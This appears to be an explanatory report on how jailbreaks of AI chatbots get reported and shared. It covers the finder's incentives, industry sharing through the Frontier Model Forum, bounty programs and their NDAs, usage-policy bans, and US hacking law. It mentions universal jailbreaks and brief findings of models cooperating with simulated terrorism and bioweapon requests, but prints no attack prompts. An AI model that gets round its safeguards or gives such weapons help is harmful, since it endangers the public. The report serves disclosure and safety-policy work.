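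One field may require only a date and another a full explanation, so the total number of fields is a poor guide to how long reporting takes. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that telling a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Their estimate is rough, and they were launching FLARE-AI, a tool meant to remove that work.

A finder can also report to CERT/CC, whose job is to notify the companies. The table shows that its form has 13 required fields, while the three developers' forms have 17 or 18 in total. But many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about the reporting options at OpenAI and Anthropic, and fewer still knew about coordinators. According to the paper, coordinators also may not reach every affected developer. Even so, a finder who knows about CERT/CC and has a jailbreak that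 affects several products would do better to start there than with the three companies' forms.

### Why the finder stops early

Each additional report takes the finder about as much work as the one before and usually brings less in return. The finder gets credit for discovering a flaw only once. Only some developers pay for jailbreaks, and a finder who wants money will go to them first, so developers that pay nothing hear last or not at all.

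In a hypothetical example, a jailbreak affects six developers. Testing it on one developer's model and writing the report takes three hours, and the finder values an hour at $100, so each report costs $300. Two of the developers pay for reports, and the finder can expect an average of $1,000 from each. The other four pay nothing. Each fix would prevent $5,000 of harm to the public.

If every company fixes the flaw once told, six reports would cost the finder $1,800 and save the public $30,000. A finder who considers only the money would stop after two reports, and the public would lose $20,000 of that benefit. An NDA that prevents the finder from telling a second company would limit the finder to one report.

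Most people who report flaws care about the public somewhat, however, and in this example that should be enough. A $300 report that prevents $5,000 of harm is worth writing for anyone who values preventing a dollar of harm to strangers at more than six cents. But if companies rarely respond, and an unpaid report has only a 10 percent chance of leading to a fix, it prevents $500 of harm on average, and the finder has to value preventing that dollar of harm at more than 60 cents. So whether companies answer may matter more than whether they pay. Shen and colleagues and Barton-Cooper got almost no response to their reports, which gives finders reason to be pessimistic.

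Academics can report a flaw to several companies with less extra work because they have to write a paper anyway and can send the draft to all of them, as the team that found the ChatGPT leak did. A hobbyist who found the same flaw would have had no paper to send and would have been less likely to get an answer.

Nobody appears to have counted how many reports stop at one company. Longpre and colleagues rely on what researchers told them, including several who had found flaws that affected more than one developer and asked where to report them. The answer was often to use several reporting systems. They say this burden "likely" discourages reporting, which is a reasonable guess but hard to check, because companies can't count reports they never receive.

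### Why companies don't tell each other

Finders would need to file fewer reports if the first company to receive one passed it on. Longpre and colleagues blame competition when companies don't. A rival's unfixed jailbreak doesn't directly harm a company, and a company with strong safeguards can advertise that its models are harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI's leaderboard makes safeguards easier to compare, which gives weaker developers a reason to improve but stronger ones less reason to help them.

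Companies have a common interest in fixing one another's flaws, because a disaster involving any chatbot could bring regulation and public anger down on all of them. But only the company that shares a finding gives up staff time and advantage to do so. In a simple example, six companies each decide whether to share a jailbreak. A company that shares loses 1 unit, and each of the other five gains half a unit. If all six share, each gains 2.5 units and loses 1, for a net gain of 1.5. But a company that keeps quiet while the other five share gains the full 2.5. Each company is better off keeping quiet whatever the others do, although all six are worse off if everyone keeps quiet than if everyone shares. Economists call this free-riding. Repeated dealings help, since companies can stop sharing with one that never contributes.

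Reputation and liability also discourage sharing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast of models that withstood outside testing, and that admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. A company that forwards a report gives its rival the embarrassing evidence. Forwarding also leaves both companies with a written record, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that such records could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favor of a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away after a public backlash. So companies clearly worry about liability, though this isn't evidence that it has stopped any of them from forwarding a jailbreak.

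Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle. Anthropic promises not to reveal a finder's name without consent, but a company can remove the name before sharing the report. A detailed report may also reveal how a company's classifiers work, which the company may want to keep from competitors as well as attackers.

Lawyers may also object to sharing reports, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on or tell each other. Companies worry that regulators will see an exchange of information as collusion. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* described rivals sharing information about outsiders who train their own models on the outputs of US models. People familiar with the matter said this sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed.

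The antitrust worry applies more to copying than to jailbreaks. Companies that share information about a competitor who undercuts their prices come close to doing what antitrust law exists to prevent, while a warning that a chatbot explains chemical weapons has little to do with prices. The companies would also benefit from looser rules, so their complaint deserves some caution. Still, a lawyer who isn't sure will usually advise silence, which leaves other companies' users at risk.

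### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The leading US developers have tried to deal with these problems through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. On March 28, 2025, the Forum announced that all of its member companies had signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as voluntary and open only to members. The six members in 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

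Under the agreement, members can share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws in advanced models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate a model and how; and worrying capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum says it keeps the scope narrow and aims at serious risks to national security and public safety, so a jailbreak that only gets a model to write explicit lyrics would presumably not be covered.

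Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. This lowers the commercial risk of sharing, because rivals aren't supposed to use a company's report to build a better product. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements also protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. If so, antitrust law is a fairly weak excuse for members not to share jailbreaks through the Forum.

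The Forum writes in its brief that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part means they must report the same matter to a regulator. Regulators might reasonably reply that some flaws are serious enough that they should be told too.

It is hard to tell how much the members use the agreement. In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum said that members had successfully shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. In the May brief it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms." It gave no number of jailbreaks shared, list of fixes or breakdown by company. The text of the agreement isn't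 public either, as a commenter on the forum GreaterWrong complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check whether or how the Forum enforces it, or whether a member that contributes nothing keeps receiving what the others send.

### Does private sharing already work?

There is a decent case that Forum members do share jailbreaks. The Forum was already helping researchers at different companies notify one another about jailbreaks before the agreement existed, for example when Anthropic published several of its own. A channel for dangerous jailbreaks ought to be confidential, so outsiders would see little of it even if companies used it often. That may explain why Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of sharing between competitors while the Forum reports that its members share.

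In the summer of 2025, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported. OpenAI found Claude more prone to certain jailbreaks than its own models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons. Both companies let a competitor publish such findings, which suggests that fear of embarrassment is not decisive. But the companies had arranged these tests, and neither had to decide what to do with an outsider's report.

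The sharing of information about model copying is weaker evidence that companies would share jailbreak findings. Each company loses revenue when someone copies its model, so it has a financial reason to cooperate, whereas a jailbreak mostly harms people outside the company.

In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to a US House subcommittee in June, Meserole (2026) argued that building on existing channels and strengthening trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He also asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law. He is probably right about speed. But as the Forum's executive director, he runs one of the existing channels, and a confidential group of six companies has two weaknesses that clearer guidance wouldn't fix.

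One weakness of sharing through the Forum is that it leaves out non-members. These include SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four models for FAR.AI to break, and the Chinese developers whose open models anyone can download. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would help if they joined. In August 2026, more than 120 technology organizations backed a plan for a separate exchange for incidents involving AI agents. When the Linux Foundation announced the plan, it said that no widely adopted framework existed for sharing AI failures in confidence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

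Outside finders also can't rely on the Forum's channel. Someone who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic can't know whether Google will hear about it through the Forum. A careful finder therefore has to report it to Google too, but others may assume that the companies have talked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. Even a yearly count of jailbreaks shared, with no details, would help finders decide whether to keep filing separate reports.

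However, a company that hears about a flaw may not fix it. Google belongs to the Forum, but sixteen months after the agreement, FAR.AI still found 249 universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI used only published techniques, which it says other leading developers already defend against. When an attack is already public, sharing another company's defense would probably help more than sharing the attack.

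## What do company reporting programs accept, and what must the researcher keep quiet?

Someone who reports a jailbreak to the model's developer usually has to follow that developer's rules, which are recent. In August 2024, many software companies ran bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws within their scope. But no tech company had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic began testing one that month, by invitation only. Under its July 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI sent reports about model behavior to a feedback form and paid nothing for them, apart from occasional awards for academic research.

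Both companies now offer tens of thousands of dollars for some jailbreaks and make participants sign an NDA first. Companies change these terms often, so the table gives the month for each entry.

| Program | Does it take jailbreaks? | Who may take part | Top payment for a jailbreak | NDA | May the finder publish, or tell other companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology bounty (July 2026) | Universal ones that unlock biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Yes | No, if the NDA matches the April 2026 terms |
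| OpenAI, safety bounty (March 2026) | No, with rare exceptions | The public | Case by case | – | – |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty (March 2026) | Universal ones that unlock biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreak program (August 2026) | Ones that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking | Anyone | Nothing | No | Yes to both, after agreeing on the timing of publication |
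| Anthropic, security bounty (May 2026) | No, Anthropic wants them by email | Anyone not under US sanctions | Nothing | – | For ordinary flaws, yes to both, but publication needs written confirmation |
| Google (August 2026) | No, users can press a feedback button | – | – | – | – |
| Meta (August 2026) | No | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI (August 2026) | No, the company gives an email address | – | – | – | – |

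The August entries come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and the others come from the companies' terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They don't discuss Microsoft's programs, so it is unclear whether they checked them.

### Anthropic's rules depend on the subject

Anthropic is strictest about weapons. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the classifiers on its most advanced models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the program as one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the March 2026 terms are narrower and require the jailbreak to draw detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers apply to Anthropic, and those it accepts join through HackerOne, a company that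 runs bug bounties for others. Anthropic shows the questions only to them and gives them free access to the model for testing.

Participants may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not reveal any jailbreak ("even resolved ones"), the questions, how the classifiers work, the models under test or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, store, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely, even though they need its consent to publish their own discoveries. Anthropic has a good reason to want some of those rights, since it needs old jailbreaks to improve its classifiers.

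Anthropic also wants the bounty to be the central channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. On a literal reading, a participant who submits a prompt from a public forum can no longer discuss that prompt outside the program. The NDA may exempt public information, as such agreements often do.

The rules are much looser for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for these after its dispute with the US government over the model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

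Anthropic's security bounty has a third set of rules, for flaws in its code and servers. In the terms of May 7, 2026, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish such flaws and wants only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation, for which it sets no deadline. Researchers therefore depend on Anthropic to answer promptly, without a date to count on like the one in CERT/CC's 45-day policy.

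Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks. For reporting them, the company gave one email address in its disclosure policy of February 2025 and a different one in the bounty terms. It does not specify in either document when someone who emails a jailbreak may publish it. The three-day deadline for acknowledging reports appears to apply only to the security flaws that the policies cover.

The differences matter most for the broadest jailbreaks. Suppose one method gets Claude Fable 5 both to write ransomware and to answer Anthropic's biology questions, and also works on Gemini. A researcher who reports it to the cyber program earns nothing but may warn Google and eventually publish. The biology bounty could pay $35,000, but the researcher would need permission to warn Google or publish. Someone who submits it to both has signed the NDA, and would be unwise to assume that the cyber program's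 looser rules apply.

### OpenAI's bounty pays more but is no more open

OpenAI has made its biology bounty more generous over time. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The next version, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), kept the top prize but asked only five biology questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private program and doubled the prize to $50,000.

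That change weakens one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints, that companies open their programs for only a month or two at a time. It fits OpenAI's earlier rounds better than its current program, and Anthropic's bounty also accepts applications all year.

Applicants to OpenAI's program give their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign an NDA. Under the April 2026 terms, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications." The word "findings" is broad enough to include the fact that a safeguard failed. Those terms also reserved the full prize for the first universal jailbreak. Someone who found another later might get a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion, or nothing, and would still be bound by the NDA.

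The prize may not cover the cost of competing for it. FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the program, above $14,200. At $14,200, a participant would need a better than 28 percent chance of winning $50,000 to break even. This is only a rough guide, because the real cost could be much higher and FAR.AI defines "universal" differently from OpenAI.

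OpenAI pays more for software flaws than for jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes base payments of up to $100,000 for exceptional findings, plus bonuses. A person who finds a serious hole in ChatGPT's servers can therefore earn more than three times as much as a person who finds a universal jailbreak. OpenAI also publishes confirmed software vulnerabilities and names the finder on request. Publishing a software flaw is safer than publishing a jailbreak, because the flaw is gone once OpenAI's engineers have fixed it.

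In March 2026, OpenAI added a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as software vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injection, for example, if the attack works at least half the time. According to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, the top payment is $7,500. The program generally excludes jailbreaks, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat what a search engine would find (OpenAI, 2026). It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps." Few jailbreaks will have such steps, because blocking one prompt usually leaves the underlying weakness in place. So someone who gets ChatGPT to explain a chemical weapon has no obvious place in this program or the one for software vulnerabilities, unless OpenAI is running a private campaign on that subject.

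### Companies that don't accept jailbreaks

Google excludes jailbreaks from its reporting program on the grounds that they take long-term work to fix, and prefers to rely on the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that reasoning. FAR.AI's results support them in Gemini's case, since FAR.AI says that other leading developers already defend against the techniques that broke Gemini.

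Even if every fix did take years, that would be a weak reason for Google to give researchers nowhere to report jailbreaks, because Google can't begin long-term work on a jailbreak it hasn't heard of. Slow fixes would justify not promising a quick repair, and perhaps not paying for reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools that Google recommends. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it offensive or unsafe, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report. A user can also file a legal complaint explaining why the answer breaks the law in their country, but Google warns that it may not act on it. These tools suit ordinary users who get one bad answer. A thumbs-down presumably also sends Google's staff the conversation, so they might work out a simple jailbreak from it. But neither tool lets a user explain that the same method works on hundreds of other questions, which is what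 makes a universal jailbreak dangerous.

SpaceXAI's bounty excludes problems with its models and directs people to an email address instead. Barton-Cooper sent his October 2025 report there and got only an automated reply. Only his account is public, and SpaceXAI's staff may have read the message and acted on it without answering. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the company has fixed the flaw, and so doesn't know when it is safe to discuss it.

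Barton-Cooper and Gleave are describing their own experience. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS Research, has found serious jailbreaks in several companies' models. Gleave's organization tests models for OpenAI, other developers and governments, so he knows the process from the inside but has a stake in how companies organize and pay for testing. Their quotations from the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties match the published terms, but outsiders can't check their account of how companies behave after receiving a report.

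In its Summer 2026 Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each a C+ on risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The grade isn't a good measure of how easy it is to report a jailbreak, because it covers more than jailbreak reporting. Google doesn't accept jailbreak reports, yet it got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for them.

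### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic pays on a sliding scale and uses an internal rubric to judge how detailed and accurate the model's dangerous answers are. It pays only for substantial amounts of harmful information, as judged by its "sole criteria and discretion." OpenAI's top prize leaves less to judgment because it requires a single prompt that gets answers to all the questions, but OpenAI still decides whether an answer counts and gives smaller awards at its discretion.

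Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that a jailbreak one company considers critical may barely interest another, and that companies have a reason to play down the reports they receive. Gleave says developers do listen to his team. But they contest the team's severity ratings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act on a given finding.

These are claims about incentives and one organization's experience, and companies also have incentives to grade fairly. A company that underrates a jailbreak leaves its own model exposed, and participants who feel cheated may stop taking part or post their next discovery publicly. Secrecy also has some justification, since publishing the questions would let people prepare answers or train against the test. However, a company could publish its grading criteria without the questions. Anthropic has done something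 close to this for hacking with its public draft severity scale.

Private grading does more harm when participants must also sign an NDA. Someone who thinks a software company has underrated a flaw can publish it after the embargo and let other experts judge, but a participant in the biology bounties can't show the evidence to anyone outside. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, users of the forum Hacker News complained that people who sign the NDA for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submission.

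### Would a time limit protect the public as well as an NDA?

The obvious reason for NDAs on jailbreaks is to keep a working method from attackers until the company has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that this risk is serious but argue that an embargo of a few months would deal with it, as it does in software security. Whether they are right depends on what the finder would reveal.

| What the finder might reveal after the fix | Could it still help an attacker? | Is a time limit enough? |
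|---|---|---|
| The dangerous answers the model gave | Yes, indefinitely | No |
| The exact prompt | Often, after small changes or on another company's model | Sometimes |
| The general technique | If the fix covers only some versions of it | Often, if the embargo lasts until the fix holds up |
| That a jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the fix took | Hardly at all | Yes |

Companies have the better argument for keeping harmful outputs secret, because instructions for making a pathogen are just as dangerous after a company updates its classifier. They also have a fair argument for keeping the exact prompt secret, since Shen and colleagues found that changing a tenth of the words could make an old jailbreak work again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave largely agree. They want researchers to be able to discuss their work in general terms, but the NDA they propose would still cover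 harmful outputs and full prompts.

The last item is harder for the companies to defend. If Anthropic fixed a universal jailbreak in March, an attacker would gain almost nothing from learning in September that it had existed, but the public would learn that the safeguard had failed and how long the repair took. The current terms let a participant reveal this only if Anthropic agrees. Anthropic may agree often, but it doesn't publish how many requests it gets or grants.

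Danger to the public is an even weaker reason to stop researchers from telling other developers about a jailbreak. A jailbreak that also works on Gemini stays dangerous until Google fixes it, and a private warning to Google doesn't inform attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position under the NDAs "legally ambiguous." Anthropic's published wording looks fairly clear, since it bars revealing any jailbreak "outside of the Program" without consent, which would include telling Google. A participant might argue that the same prompt run on Gemini is a separate discovery about Google's product, but few people would want to risk a legal dispute over it. The published terms also make no exception for telling a government.

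Anthropic's cyber program shows that the company can manage without an NDA in at least one dangerous field. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber and biology programs differ because of outside pressure, since Anthropic needed to show the US government a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. Another explanation is that defenders who learn how a model helps attackers break into computers can repair the computers, but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen in the same way. Both may be true. The difference between the fields is a reason to keep biological answers and prompts secret for longer, but not to stop a researcher from warning Google.

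Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA just to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when it might not pay. Some people evidently think the money and free access are worth it. Those who don't can report only by email, if at all. The NDA doesn't bind criminals who find the same jailbreak, so it protects the public only if participants would otherwise have published dangerous details, and the people most likely to publish them are probably the least likely to sign.

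### Does fear of liability make companies ignore reports?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies like SpaceXAI might leave jailbreak reports unanswered to avoid creating written records, which legal scholars have warned can help plaintiffs prove negligence. Their other evidence is OpenAI's support for SB 3444, the bill to limit developers' liability, and the fact that SpaceXAI did not answer the report.

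The warning describes an incentive but doesn't show that any company has acted on it. OpenAI supported SB 3444, while Anthropic opposed it from the start, and its spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Yet both companies run programs that generate the kind of records a plaintiff would want, and Anthropic reserves the right to store submissions indefinitely. If fear of such records were decisive, these companies would be unlikely to have set up the programs.

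Ignoring a report also doesn't erase the record of it, because the finder has a copy of the email and the automated reply shows that it arrived. A jury might think worse of a company that ignored a warning about chemical weapons than of one that investigated and fixed the problem imperfectly. A company worried about lawsuits has a stronger reason never to open a reporting channel than to ignore reports, because without a channel it receives fewer warnings.

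An unanswered email may also have an ordinary explanation, such as too few staff, too many messages or nobody in charge of the inbox. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention understaffing and disorganization, and say only that the silence "may" reflect more than that. Piao, Li and Woods found that more than a third of the AI companies they studied gave outsiders no way to report any flaw, including ordinary software flaws, which companies have handled for decades. That looks more like neglect than legal strategy. Internal messages in which lawyers advised staff not to log or answer jailbreak reports would be much better evidence of a legal strategy, and would most likely come out through a lawsuit or a former employee.

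## Can testing a model get a researcher banned, sued or prosecuted?

Testing a chatbot's safeguards without permission breaks the rules of every leading developer and can get the researcher's account banned. A lawsuit is much less likely than a ban, and a prosecution is less likely still. No lawsuit or prosecution over good-faith jailbreak research appears to be on the public record. The legal risk rises sharply when a test reaches other people's data or could produce sexual images of children.

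### What the contracts forbid

Anyone who opens an account agrees to a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate its list of forbidden uses, so a user who breaks one of those rules also breaches the contract. Paying for API access doesn't exempt a user from such rules. OpenAI repeats its ban on bypassing safety measures in its agreement for business customers, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* hold developers to the same rules as other users.

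The table draws on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the policy of SpaceXAI (listed in the table as SpaceXSI).

| Developer | What users may not do | Who may do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | "specific partners" that OpenAI approves case by case |
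| Anthropic | Bypass guardrails on purpose, for example by jailbreaking | Anyone with "prior authorization" |
| Google | Generate or distribute content that helps people get around safety filters | Google "may make exceptions", including for scientific and educational reasons |
| SpaceXSI | Circumvent safeguards | Members of an official red team, or anyone with written consent |

OpenAI's version takes effect on November 20, 2026. The company doesn't list the ban on safety testing among the changes, so the ban is probably not new. OpenAI also lets people use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", so it's unclear exactly which tests are banned. Presumably a researcher can measure how often ChatGPT gets medical questions wrong but can't try to make it explain how to poison someone. Testing whether it gives women worse medical advice than men could be allowed or banned, because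 it is both an evaluation and a safety test that OpenAI didn't ask for.

Google's rule covers distributing such content as well as generating it, but it applies only to what people do with generative AI in Google's products. It could cover someone who develops a jailbreak on Gemini and then posts the result. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* mentions exceptions for academic and journalistic uses, but Google doesn't explain in the policy how to ask for one. A researcher might find out whether an exception applies only after losing access.

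SpaceXAI's exception now requires written consent. xAI's older wording accepted the company's "official blessing", and an informal email from an employee might have counted as that.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025. It concludes that research on breaching guardrails, "red-teaming or not, would be prohibited despite its importance." It also finds that Google's rules are spread over several documents, which makes it hard for users to tell which ones apply. Davidson and colleagues studied the terms and acknowledge that they didn't interview researchers, so their study is good evidence of what the companies may punish but doesn't show how often they do.

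The bounty programs give researchers the clearest permission to test, and the biology ones require an NDA. Some companies also promise legal protection to people who report flaws, but most of those promises cover ordinary security holes. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI went further than most by extending its promise to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, to academic work on model safety. It is unclear how that promise fits with a ban on unsolicited safety testing. Meta reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes its promise hard to rely on in a dispute.

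### How a test turns into a ban

Software does the first screening of most users. Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a documentation page for its cloud customers, describes classifiers that look for suspicious activity, after which Google may log and examine the customer's prompts. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, says that Google also uses human reviewers and looks for attempts to get around safety protections, among other things.

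A classifier can recognize a request for a nerve agent but not the reason for it. A careful researcher may trigger it more often than a casual troublemaker, because measuring how often a jailbreak works means sending the same forbidden request hundreds of times.

Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation by warning the user, slowing the account down, suspending it or closing it. It tells users that running into a block isn't a violation by itself. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to customers who use its programming interface depend on thresholds for the whole account, so in a university lab that shares one account, a single student's jailbreak tests could count against everybody. At Google, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on Gemini and on the user's Google account, which for many people also holds their email and documents.

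All three companies accept appeals. Anthropic's figures give some idea of their outcomes, but they cover bans of every kind, including those on people in countries it doesn't serve.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | about 3% | about 11% |

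The first column comes from Anthropic (2025) and the second from Anthropic (2026). Bans rose more than sixteenfold in a year. A higher success rate for appeals could mean that Anthropic now reviews them more generously or that it bans more people by mistake. Neither column shows how researchers fare. A researcher who did jailbreak the model has a weak appeal because the ban was correct under the rules, so they can only ask for mercy or for permission after the fact.

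Companies have suspended researchers for this kind of testing, and Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that some had no chance to appeal. Opening a new account to get around a ban is risky. Anthropic explicitly forbids it, and it may turn a contract problem into a legal one.

### Could a company sue over the contract alone?

A developer could sue a jailbreaker for breach of contract, but it would have to prove a loss, and one person typing prompts rarely causes much. Banning the account is also cheaper and attracts less attention than suing someone for showing that the product was unsafe.

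The terms still favor OpenAI. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), a user generally has to contest a suspension in private arbitration, unless the user opted out in time or the claim is small enough for small claims court. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. Either side may go to court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services", but OpenAI is far more likely to need that option than its users are. Residents of the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have separate terms.

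The closest a leading developer has come to suing over the testing of its model may be OpenAI's dispute with the New York Times. The newspaper sued OpenAI over copyright after prompting ChatGPT to reproduce its articles. Klyman and colleagues note that OpenAI, in trying to get the case dismissed, alleged that this prompting amounted to hacking. The newspaper was gathering evidence for its lawsuit, not doing safety research, but the allegation shows that a company under pressure may describe unwelcome prompting as an attack.

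### US computer crime law

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). The part most relevant to testing makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or exceeding authorized access. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. The basic offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years in cases such as hacking for financial gain. A victim may also sue if it can show certain kinds of harm, most commonly losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

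A jailbreaker with an ordinary account clearly has authorization to use the chatbot. The harder question is whether they exceed "authorized access", which the Supreme Court addressed in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. His department allowed him to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held, six to three, that he had not violated the Act. A person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not by using permitted access for a bad reason. The majority said the government's broader reading would criminalize breaking a website's terms of service.

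This is reassuring for someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account, because they have access to the model and are using it for a purpose the company dislikes. However, the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier can. A prosecutor could also argue that a classifier is such a barrier and that the dangerous answer behind it is off limits. The better argument is that the answer doesn't exist until the model writes it, so there is no equivalent of a locked file. That argument is weaker if the jailbreak reveals something stored, such as a hidden system prompt.

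An earlier decision is more worrying for people who have already lost an account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough to violate the Act. But it also held that Power Ventures acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after Facebook had expressly told it to stop. A banned researcher who opens a second account to check whether the developer has fixed a jailbreak is in a somewhat similar position. That check is legally riskier than the original test, even if it is entirely responsible.

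### Would prosecutors leave a researcher alone?

In May 2022, the Justice Department instructed its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act over good-faith security research. Under the department's definition, which Longpre and colleagues quote, the person must access the computer only to test, investigate or fix "a security flaw or vulnerability", do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The department also announced that breaking a website's terms of service would not by itself justify federal charges.

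Whether this protects AI research depends on what counts as a security flaw.

- Getting an AI assistant to leak another user's files reveals a security flaw in the usual sense, so the policy should apply.
- Getting a chatbot to explain a chemical weapon is arguable. The tester has defeated a safeguard, but Google and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their own vulnerability programs, and a prosecutor could cite that.
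- Finding that a chatbot gives racist answers or bad medical advice doesn't fit the definition, because nobody's security has failed.

Longpre and colleagues evidently saw the gap, since their own proposal widens the definition to include any behavior that a developer's rules normally forbid. The gap matters less for someone who tests for bias through their own account, because they probably haven't broken a hacking law and hardly need an exemption from it. It matters more if the test involves a second account after a ban, or an AI agent that can open other people's records.

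The policy also requires that the information serve security or safety. A finder who reports privately, or publishes the result without the method, can easily show that it did, but someone who posts a working jailbreak for fun would find that harder.

Even where it applies, the policy is an instruction to federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer crime laws, or stop a company from suing.

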